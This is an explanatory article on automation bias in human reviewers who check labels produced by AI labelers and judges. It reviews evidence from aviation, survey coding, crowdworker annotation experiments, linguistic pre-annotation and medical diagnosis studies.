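# Automation bias in human reviewers who check machine-generated labels

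## What is automation bias, and where do humans check machine labels?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself, even when the suggestion is wrong. Psychologists first studied it among pilots. It is also relevant to the more routine work of checking the labels that AI models attach to data.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get rid of a wasp nest. The chatbot recommends a shop-bought spray and warns the user to keep children away, but further down it also suggests pouring petrol into the nest and lighting it. A second model labels the exchange "safe" and gives the spray and the warning as its reason. A human reviewer sees the exchange, the label and the reason on one screen, with buttons to approve or reject, and clicks approve, so the wrong label now has human approval.

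The second model is an AI labeler, a model that assigns labels, scores or preferences to data. An AI labeler that rates another model's outputs, as this one does, is usually called an AI judge. The reason given for its label is the rationale, and the person who checks the label is the reviewer. This is label-visible review, because the reviewer sees the machine's label before judging the item.

### Where the labels go

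Many such labels end up in training sets. A filter for dangerous answers learns from examples marked "safe" and "unsafe", so the wasp answer would teach it to treat petrol as safe. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which people and models together produce the datasets that train the next models, and any mistake the people let through becomes part of those models.

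Developers also use labels to evaluate models. If a company compares two versions of a chatbot by the share of answers an AI judge marks "safe", and the judge regularly misses one kind of hazard, the version that produces more of that hazard does not get a lower score for it.

The third use is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. With AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, used this method for harmlessness. A model chose the less harmful of two answers by reference to written principles, and its choices were used to train the reward model. A consistent labeling mistake does more damage here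 than in an ordinary dataset, because training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

The volume and cost of this labeling prevent most projects from having people do all of it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give a longer-term reason to use AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap between a system's abilities and its overseer's widens, so they plan to use AI for part of the oversight of sufficiently powerful systems. People would then increasingly handle only a sample of the work.

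Projects use that sample to estimate the error rate of the full set. Suppose a project draws 500 labels at random from 50,000, and reviewers reject 10 of them. The project reports an error rate of 2% and infers that about 1,000 labels in the whole set are wrong. The margin of error is roughly 1.2 percentage points either way, but it covers only chance variation in which labels were drawn, not wrong labels that a reviewer approved. The calculation assumes that reviewers judge each item independently of the model's label. If the reviewers mostly went along with the model, the 2% reflects how often they objected more than how often the model erred. On automated decisions in general, the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), says that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not become a way to deflect accountability.

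### From control rooms to cockpits

Concern about relying on people to check automated systems predates machine learning. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described chemical plants and flight decks where engineers had replaced manual control with automatic systems but kept a human operator to monitor them. The irony is that the engineers installed the system because it did the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to make sure it was doing the job well. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot retrace its decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge also held that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, and that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has run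 acceptably for a long time. Plants tried to force operators to pay attention by making them keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A reviewer can click approve at least as easily as a plant operator can write down a number. But the operator has to keep up with a running process, while a reviewer can look at a label for as long as the employer will pay for. Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible, which is too strong a word for checking most labels.

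*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 aviation simulation in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake. In 1998, after a study of airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave automation bias its standard definition: errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

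The definition covers two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as the pilots did with the engine. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Both occur in labeling, and the workflow determines which one a project gets. If reviewers see every sampled label and approve a wrong "safe" label, they make a commission error. If the model forwards only the answers it flags as suspicious, and reviewers could open the rest but never do, they make an omission error when they miss the petrol advice.

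Skitka measured both kinds of error in one experiment, reported in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates worked through simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

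Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aided students also followed wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six. Only one of them never followed it, and 23.1% followed it every time. The gap on the unannounced events is a clear case of over-reliance, which means doing worse with machine help than without it on items where the machine is wrong.

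The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. By subtraction, the aided group gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If all events mattered equally, it would be right to keep the aid. If the students had been hired to catch the aid's failures, only the results on those 12 events would matter.

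One more result complicates the obvious explanation, which is that the students trusted the aid too much. On average they put its reliability at around 82%, when in fact it was 94%. They thought less of it than it deserved and followed it anyway. (These were students with a joystick task competing for their attention, so the size of the effect need not carry over to people reading labels.)

### Complacency, anchoring and two strengths of bias

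Complacency is checking an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. Researchers had mostly treated it as a separate subject from automation bias until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both literatures and proposed a single model based on attention. They found complacency where people juggle several tasks and manual work competes with the automated task. Label reviewers generally have one task in front of them, but Jovchevski and colleagues point to a 2017 review that found automation bias in single-task work as well, such as reading heart traces and looking for cancer on scans. A label with an approve button beside it recommends a specific action, and Jovchevski and colleagues also report, from Parasuraman and Manzey, that the bias is stronger with aids that do this than with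 aids that only support the user's analysis.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the wasp nest example, a reviewer who approves without reading as far as the petrol shows weak bias, because they did not consult the evidence available to them. A reviewer who reads the petrol line, feels uneasy, and approves anyway because they assume the model's label is right shows strong bias. On their account, both cases require that contradicting evidence was available, and an error forced by an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias at all. That restriction makes sense for their purpose, which is to work out what the reviewer did wrong. It matters much less for data quality, since the wrong label enters the training set either way.

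Anchoring, the pull of an initial value on a later judgment, is a related effect that can occur without a machine. Suppose an AI judge scores an essay 8 out of 10, and a reviewer who would have given it a 4 without seeing that score settles on 6. The reviewer disagreed with the AI judge, but its score still raised theirs. Complacency would not explain this if the reviewer had read the essay carefully.

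### The same problem in survey offices

Long before they had AI labelers, survey researchers dealt with reviewers who could see the label they were checking. A respondent describes a job in a few words, a coder turns the description into an occupation code, and a second coder checks the result. Survey methodologists call this dependent verification when the second coder can see the first coder's code. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, report that such checkers miss at least 50% of the errors. They also found that people asked to correct an incomplete list of housing units, which survey organizations use to draw samples, added only 81% of the missing units.

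In this tradition the first answer typically came from a person. So at least some of the errors in checking machine labels probably come from seeing an answer before forming one, rather than from trust in machines. The survey profession responded with independent verification, in which the checker works without seeing the first result (blind relabeling is the equivalent for AI labels). Lyberg and colleagues note that independent verification finds more errors but costs more, is harder to administer and produces errors of its own, which is why they wanted to understand dependent verification well enough to fix it.

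Their framework has four principles, which Beck and colleagues carried over to AI suggestions:

- People try to save mental effort. If rejecting a label means typing in the right one, approving is the cheaper click.
- They decide by rules of thumb. A few good labels at the start of a batch may settle a reviewer's opinion of all the rest.
- Liking, familiarity or trust in a source can overrule reasoning, so a reviewer's general attitude to AI may affect what that reviewer catches.
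- They expect a system to follow some logic and not to err at random. An odd label then looks like the product of a rule the reviewer has not understood.

Beck and colleagues turned the first three into testable predictions. They did not do this for the fourth because their experiment gave them no way to observe whether a reviewer was assuming a hidden logic.

### Counting what reviewers catch

The experiment by Beck and colleagues also shows how to keep score. Crowdworkers saw a table from a company report above a line such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the figure correct or incorrect. Experts had already established the true figures. A label that researchers treat as true for this purpose is a reference label, and with one in hand every decision falls into one of four cells. Here they are for an invented batch of 1,000 labels, 100 of them wrong:

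| | Machine label correct | Machine label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves | 855 (right decision) | 40 (undercorrection) |
| Reviewer rejects | 45 (overcorrection) | 60 (error caught) |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

The rates come from the columns:

- Catch rate = wrong labels rejected ÷ all wrong labels = 60 ÷ 100 = 60%
- Undercorrection rate = wrong labels approved ÷ all wrong labels = 40 ÷ 100 = 40%, which is one minus the catch rate
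- Overcorrection rate = correct labels rejected ÷ all correct labels = 45 ÷ 900 = 5%

Overall accuracy is (855 + 60) ÷ 1,000, or 91.5%. A reviewer who approved every label without reading it would score 90%, only 1.5 percentage points lower.

A working project usually has no reference labels, so its team sees only the row totals of 895 approvals and 105 rejections. From these, the team would estimate the model's error rate at 10.5%, very close to the true 10%. The estimate is close only because the 45 needless rejections happen to roughly offset the 40 missed errors, and the team can't tell this from the totals.

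Two reviewers can also differ in their catch rates for quite different reasons. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analyzing oversight with signal detection theory, a framework for decisions about faint or ambiguous signals. Here the signal is a wrong label. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong labels from correct ones. The decision criterion is how suspicious a label must look before the reviewer clicks reject. The textbook measure of sensitivity is

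d′ = z(catch rate) − z(overcorrection rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the batch above, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. A second reviewer who catches 80% of the errors looks far better, but if that reviewer also rejects about 15% of the correct labels, d′ is again about 1.9. The second reviewer is no better at telling the two apart, only quicker to reject.

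The right remedy depends on why a reviewer accepts a wrong label. A reviewer who does not read the item has little to go on, so sensitivity, the ability to tell good labels from bad, falls. Telling this reviewer to be stricter will mostly make them reject more good labels. A reviewer who reads the item, has doubts and defers to the model has a criterion problem, meaning they need too much evidence before they reject a label, and the same instruction might help. These cases seem to correspond to weak and strong automation bias respectively, though real reviewers no doubt mix them.

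The criterion can also shift toward rejection, so that people sometimes reject good automated advice, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Beck and colleagues cite work from 2015 in which people turned away from an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans overall. The table lists this as overcorrection, and each needless rejection can replace a correct label with a wrong one. Which tendency is stronger seems to depend on how hard the task is and how much the person knows about AI. A low catch rate alone doesn't establish automation bias, because the reviewer may have found the item too hard and would have got it wrong even without seeing a label.

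## How often do annotators accept wrong machine labels?

An experiment needs reference labels to measure how often annotators accept wrong machine labels. It also needs a control group that labels the items without seeing the machine's suggestions, to show how hard the items are. Two recent experiments with crowdworkers provide the most detailed evidence on review with the machine's labels visible, but one has no reference labels and the other has no control group.

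### Suggested tags for conversations

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowdworkers to tag excerpts from group conversations held in New York in 2022, in which residents discussed how they found help and decided about vaccines during the pandemic. The crowdworkers chose all the tags that applied from 20 that community workers had written for these conversations, such as "Family & Friends" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people tagged each of 200 excerpts, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

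A control group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw tags that GPT-4 had picked. One group saw them listed after the excerpt as "Suggested tags:", another saw them listed as "Suggested tags from AI:", and the third saw them already highlighted in the answer form. The researchers repeated the plain "Suggested tags:" list with tags from a second model, Llama 3.1 70B. They also compared a plain list with a control group on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

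The preprint reports 410 annotators, while the version that Schroeder and colleagues published at the ACL conference reports 350. Both give about 7,000 annotations. The lower number matches the study design, in which seven groups each had five people annotate each of 200 excerpts, for a total of 7,000 annotations. Each person was assigned 20, which gives 350 people. The results below come from the preprint and therefore correspond to the count of 410.

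Without suggestions, the majority vote included 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had picked for the New York excerpts. With suggestions it included 81–87%, depending on the format. The gap was also wide when the researchers required more of the five annotators to agree:

| Annotators who had to choose the tag | GPT-4's tags chosen, no suggestions | GPT-4's tags chosen, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
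| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Unanimous agreement was highest, at 38%, when the suggestions were highlighted in the form. Mentioning that the tags came from an AI made no notable difference to how helpful people found them. Llama's suggestions influenced people less, with 65% of its tags reaching a three-person majority.

Saving clicks does not explain this very well. Annotators who saw a plain list still had to find and select each tag, so ignoring the list would have taken fewer clicks than following it. The groups with GPT-4's suggestions also took longer, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for the control group. Some of the extra time probably went on a question that only the assisted groups answered, about how helpful the suggestions were, so the suggestions could still have saved a little time on the labeling itself.

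People who saw suggestions on the New York excerpts felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better. Each batch also contained two easy items, on which nearly everyone in an earlier trial had agreed, to test whether people understood the task. Annotators failed 11.6% of these, with no significant difference between the groups. So the assisted annotators seem to have kept reading, although the easy items can't show whether they judged harder ones less well.

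The suggestions also changed how good GPT-4 appeared to be. The usual score for this kind of tagging is F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of the model's tags that also appear in the reference labels, with recall, the share of the reference tags that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-4 had an average F1 score of .47 when measured against the control group's majority votes, and .79 when measured against the votes of people who had seen its tags as a plain list. GPT-4's tags were identical in both calculations, and only the human labels had changed. Llama's score rose in the same way, from .44 to .79. GPT-4's score rose from .20 to .76 on the tag "Health Education & Support", but did not change on "Discussion of post-pandemic future", where it already scored .81 against the control group.

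Anyone studying the conversations would also have drawn different conclusions depending on which group's labels they used. The control group found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decision on data. The group that saw GPT-4's plain list found 19, which made relying on data one of the more common personal motives instead of a rare one.

### Were the suggested tags wrong?

The experiment cannot settle this, because these tags have no agreed right answer. In an earlier trial, agreement among annotators working alone was only low to medium. Annotators can easily overlook a tag when they have 20 to consider, and the suggestions may have reminded them of tags they would have accepted on reflection.

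The scores fit this charitable reading surprisingly well. If each model matched the truth at about .79 and the two models made unrelated mistakes, they would match each other at roughly .79 × .79, or .62. Schroeder and colleagues found an F1 score of .62 when they compared Llama's tags with GPT-4's. This may be a coincidence, but it does mean that the rise to .79 is not in itself evidence that people accepted bad tags.

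*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labeled what multilingual text reveals about its speakers, gives some evidence that annotators overlook a lot. Its annotators worked through more than 10,000 items, and the labels they assigned were nearly always right, with precision above .9 for eight of nine labels. But they often missed about half of what they should have labeled (recall of about .5). In several cases a model had found what they missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian". These figures come from a subset chosen largely because people and the model disagreed, so they probably overstate how much people miss in general.

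Schroeder and colleagues are more worried about the opposite possibility, that a model may apply a tag in a different sense and that annotators who see its suggestions may drift towards that sense. The very low starting score on "Health Education & Support" would fit this.

On either reading, the assisted labels are no longer an independent check on GPT-4. A developer who used them to evaluate the model would partly be comparing it with itself, and would report .79 instead of the .47 it gets against labels from people working alone. *WhoSaidIt* cites this study as one reason for answer-first review, in which annotators record their own answer before they see the model's.

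### Emissions figures with known answers

Beck and colleagues, whose task of checking emissions figures in tables supplied the scoring terms above, did have reference labels. They also controlled the errors by writing the "AI" suggestions by hand, and they modeled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with such tables. Each of their 2,784 participants checked ten tables.

The experiment varied three things at once, which made eight groups:

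- Participants who rejected a figure either had to type in the correct one or did not.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the participants could win a bonus for accuracy.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, since the first three were part of the manipulation. Four of those seven suggestions were wrong. The catch rate varied greatly with the kind of error:

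| What was wrong with the suggested figure | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| A typing error, such as a confused digit | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong cell, for another year or category of emissions | about 77% |
| A figure that the task's rules excluded | 31% |

These rates come from the 2025 preprint and match those in an earlier draft, which is a chapter of Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025). Beck and colleagues published the journal version in *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, with the same 2,784 participants and main findings.

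Averaged over the four wrong suggestions, participants caught about 67% of the errors and approved the rest. That average depends heavily on the mix of errors. People could catch the first two kinds by comparing the suggestion with the table. To catch the third, they had to apply rules about what counts as a company's emissions, such as the rule that the figure must cover all its facilities. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but 69% of participants approved a figure that broke them.

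Another table in the same experiment suggests that the 31% does not reflect deference to the machine. The suggested figure for the phone maker BlackBerry was correct, but only 21% of participants accepted it. Seeing that it was correct required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Participants seem to have misunderstood the rules in both cases, which led them to approve a wrong figure in one and reject a correct figure in the other.

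The 31% also seems to rest on a single table, since there were four wrong suggestions and four kinds of error (the two wrong-cell errors share a row above). That is too few tables to assume the same rate for rule-based errors in general. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they were unable to include a control group, so nobody knows how many participants would have picked the excluded figure on their own.

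Whatever the cause, this pattern is a problem for projects that rely on reviewers to catch a model's subtler mistakes. Reviewers most often approved the errors that required an understanding of the rules to spot. If an AI labeler misapplies a complicated exception in a safety policy, a reviewer who doesn't understand the exception either will approve the label, and that approval won't be evidence that the label is correct.

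### The cost of saying no

Participants rejected fewer figures when they had to type in a correction for each one they rejected. They accepted more wrong figures, as the researchers had predicted from the principle that people save effort, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and time spent.

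The requirement to find the right figure seems to have raised people's decision criterion, meaning they wanted more evidence before rejecting a suggested figure. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell right figures from wrong ones, seems to have stayed about the same. Laziness may explain the shift, but another possible reason is that people who have to find the right figure sometimes discover that the suggested one was correct.

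Catching fewer errors is a real loss if the review is meant to find the model's mistakes. A review meant to produce an accurate dataset also needs to avoid needless rejections, and accuracy came out about even. Beck and colleagues suggest that projects that want more corrections should have one group judge the labels and another replace the rejected ones. That should remove the penalty for rejecting a label. By the same evidence, it should also bring back some needless rejections, so the second group would need a way to restore labels that were right.

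### First impressions, money and attitudes

Whether the first three suggested figures were correct or wrong had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven. This is evidence against the idea that early labels determine a reviewer's opinion of the rest, at least over ten items. Three items are probably too few to test for complacency.

Other annotators do seem to adjust to the quality of the machine's labels. Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff compared three tools for adding grammatical labels to text in an Alsatian dialect in *Pre-annotation Matters*. They found that annotators changed how much effort they put into corrections depending on how good they thought the labels were.

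The bonus did not improve accuracy either. The most accurate 10% of participants received £0.75 on top of the £1.95 payment for the task. For someone with an average chance of winning, the bonus was worth 7.5 pence, or about 4% extra, so the result is weak evidence against paying for accuracy in general. Beck and colleagues also suspect that participants were already doing their best and that the task was too difficult for them to do better.

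In the earlier draft in Beck's thesis, participants who were offered the bonus and also had to type in corrections rejected fewer figures than either condition alone would predict, which hints that the bonus could backfire. This could easily be chance, because the analysis tested many effects and the later preprint reports that including such combinations did not meaningfully change the main results.

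A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with a more favorable view of AI later approved more wrong figures and were less accurate. In the thesis's analysis, their odds of approving a wrong figure were about 38% higher than those of the more skeptical half. Participants who had not taken the survey, more than half of the total, performed much like the more favorable respondents. A project that recruits crowdworkers without asking about their views might therefore expect them to approve wrong labels at a rate closer to that of the more favorable group.

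According to the journal abstract, these attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. But in the thesis's regression table, time on the task and one demographic variable have larger coefficients than attitudes do. The thesis divides attitudes into two halves and the preprint uses four groups, which may change the ranking. The researchers measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so some other trait could explain why skeptics caught more errors.

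There is also reason to doubt that skeptics would be more accurate elsewhere, because they rejected more correct figures as well as more wrong ones. When four in seven suggestions are wrong, a general inclination to reject improves accuracy, and a participant who rejected everything would have scored 57%. In a batch where one label in twenty is wrong, the same inclination could easily create more mistakes than it removes. A project that wants to hire skeptics would benefit from first measuring how often they reject correct labels.

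Across all participants, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy, but in the regression the fastest quarter did clearly worse than everyone else. The other three quarters barely differed from one another, and their odds of approving a wrong figure were 42% to 48% lower than the fastest quarter's. Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds on average) as on correct ones (55 seconds).

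### What linguists found before chatbots

For more than 30 years, computational linguists have had annotators correct machine output, a practice they call pre-annotation. Most have been fairly happy with it. The builders of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English sentences with their grammar marked up, reported in 1993 that correcting a program's output was faster than annotating from scratch and produced more accurate labels and more agreement between annotators.

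Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, used parts of the same collection to look for side effects. They had people label each word's part of speech, either from scratch or by correcting the output of various automatic taggers. Quality improved, and even a fairly inaccurate tagger made the work faster, but biases also appeared. According to Beck and colleagues' summary, mistakes left over from pre-annotation are more systematic than those people make when working from scratch, which are closer to random. A model trained on the labels can average out some random mistakes but will learn consistent ones.

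*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the more careful comparisons between correcting a parser's output and annotating from scratch. Four annotators marked the grammar of Czech sentences, deciding for each word which other word it depends on. They used both methods but never saw the same text twice. Without any other aids, they got 96.5% of these links right with either method.

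Annotators who corrected the parser's output got 3.5% of the links wrong, the same as annotators who worked from scratch, but they missed many of the parser's errors. On a larger sample from the same source, the parser alone got about 6.7% of the links wrong. If it did about as well on the texts in the experiment, the annotators removed only about half of its errors, net of any they introduced.

Reviewers can miss a large share of the machine's errors without making the final labels less accurate, provided that the machine is good and people labeling without it would do no better. But the mistakes that remain may be less varied. When two people label a sentence from scratch, they often make different mistakes, and comparing their work exposes some of them. If both instead correct the same parser's output, they can leave the same error in place, and comparing their work won't reveal it.

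Agreement between annotators is a poor measure of quality when they have all seen the same suggestions, because they can agree by accepting the same errors. Beck and colleagues point out that several studies favorable to pre-annotation relied on agreement. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, unanimous agreement with GPT-4's tags rose from 8% to as much as 38%, which a team tracking only agreement would have counted as an improvement.

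### Does it at least save time?

Suggestions are usually shown to save time, but studies conflict on whether they do. Mikulová and colleagues found that correcting labels was faster than annotating from scratch. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts took 25% less time to extract details of news events with AI help, and adopted 60% of the details it proposed. In *The Impact of Automatic Pre-annotation in Clinical Note Data Element Extraction* (2018), two testers produced better labels with pre-annotation but saved no significant amount of time.

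How much time a suggestion saves may depend on how much of the work it replaces. Marking up a whole sentence takes many separate actions, and a good parser does most of them in advance. Choosing tags for an excerpt takes a lot of reading and only a few clicks, and a careful reviewer still has to do the reading.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) is a small study whose results differ from those of Schroeder and colleagues on both time and influence. Two annotators reviewed a model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 short texts and agreed with the model between 70% and 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. They decided that showing the labels was worthwhile and did so for the next 160 texts. This is weak evidence that the labels had little influence, because there were only two annotators and both had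 already seen the model's labels for 40 texts before working without them. The study does show how a project can have sensible reasons for letting reviewers see the model's labels.

### Experiments closer to the full design

Neither of the two crowdworker experiments seems to have been directly replicated by late 2026. A study of hiring decisions comes closer to combining their strengths. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between job candidates, either without help or with recommendations that the researchers had deliberately biased to varying degrees. Because the résumés were AI-written and the recommendations simulated, the team controlled both.

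The control group, who saw no recommendations, showed little bias in their choices. When the recommendations were severely biased, people followed them around 90% of the time, and the control group shows that they would not have made the same biased choices alone. But choosing a candidate, unlike checking a figure against a table, has no single right answer that a reviewer could look up, so the 90% is not an estimate of how often annotators accept wrong labels.

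Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, studied people with relevant training. They gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, which they labeled as coming from either a person or an AI.

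## Do experts resist wrong machine suggestions better?

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be particularly easy to influence, and leave open whether subject experts would follow a model less. A team worried about this influence on its reviewers could therefore hire specialists. Most of the evidence on specialists comes from medicine, where researchers have given doctors wrong suggestions for cases with known answers.

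### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI had produced, though the AI was fictitious. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

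| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. They still gave the wrong rating to more than half of the mammograms that had a wrong suggestion.

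All three groups departed from correct suggestions about equally often, between 18% and 20% of the time. The very experienced radiologists overruled more of the wrong suggestions without overruling more of the correct ones, so they had better sensitivity in signal detection terms and were not simply quicker to reject. The skeptical crowdworkers who checked emissions figures, by contrast, rejected more suggestions of both kinds.

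The inexperienced radiologists departed from about 20% of the correct suggestions and gave the right rating on about 20% of the wrong ones. On those numbers they could barely tell the two apart. (Their catch rate may have been higher than 20%, because someone who rejects a wrong category can still replace it with another wrong one.)

The fall from 80% to 20% probably overstates the harm, because the study had no unaided readings. The 80% includes any help from the correct suggestions, and nobody knows how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 difficult mammograms without suggestions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than clinical systems make, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. Sánchez concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but that the study can't show how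 large the effect is in routine screening.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten mammography readers judge 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, 2026). The readers showed over-reliance in the strict sense, because in cases where the tool missed a cancer, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

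False alarms had the opposite result. When the tool marked something on a normal mammogram, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases with the tool and 21% without it. One possible reason is that the tool gave each mark a suspicion score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured readers. In one published example, the marks on a normal mammogram scored between 10 and 35, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two with the tool.

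If the same thing happens in labeling, specialists would be a better safeguard against an AI labeler that flags too much than against one that flags too little. But the study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose many cases that the tool got wrong.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a real model's prediction. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. The experts did better overall with the model, but in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction.

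That 7% can't be compared directly with the mammography results, which look worse, because the two figures have different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assisted estimates, including those where the model was right, while Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at the wrong suggestions. Some experts would also have changed their estimate on a second look without any model. More experienced pathologists relied on the model less, which could mean they caught more of its errors, or they also ignored more of its good predictions.

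### Doctors trained to question a chatbot

Doctors may need to understand AI as well as medicine to resist wrong suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

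In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given sound recommendations averaged 84.9% and the group given flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively.

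These averages dilute the effect because they include three cases where both groups had sound recommendations. If the whole difference came from the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each. The drop was probably larger among the physicians who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all.

The training may still have helped. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. But a project can't assume that a course on the weaknesses of language models will make its reviewers immune to the models' errors.

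### A model's own mistakes on rare blood diseases

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, used a model's own errors. They recruited 28 physicians at a hospital in Chengdu, half of them blood specialists, and gave each five cases. The physicians recorded a diagnosis, saw ten candidate diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1 and answered again, then read the model's reasoning and answered a third time.

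The list of candidate diagnoses raised the non-specialists' scores enough that they no longer differed significantly from the specialists' scores. The specialists, who had started with high scores, did not improve significantly. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, which Yu and colleagues call a biased output, the benefit largely disappeared, and some physicians did worse than they had alone. The odds of failing to improve were about 46 times higher with a biased list, and the model's reasoning did not restore the benefit.

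The number is weaker evidence of deference than it appears. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to almost 5,900. A list without the correct diagnosis can also hardly lead anyone to it, so we should expect no improvement even from physicians who gave the list no undue weight. The comparison combines physicians who kept their first answer with those who switched to a worse one, and the model could have misled only those who switched. Physicians did rate the biased outputs as less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis.

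### Policy experts who assign topics

The experiment closest to label review is in *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024). Four international policy experts labeled interviews about AI policy in India, choosing from 20 agreed topics for each paragraph. Each expert labeled one transcript alone and another that already showed GPT-4's labels, which they were told to check and correct where necessary.

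Choi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0% when two labelers agree no more than expected by chance and 100% when they agree completely. Agreement between the experts and GPT-4 averaged 43.9% when the experts worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its labels. It was higher when the labels were visible on all four transcripts, by about 9 to about 48 points.

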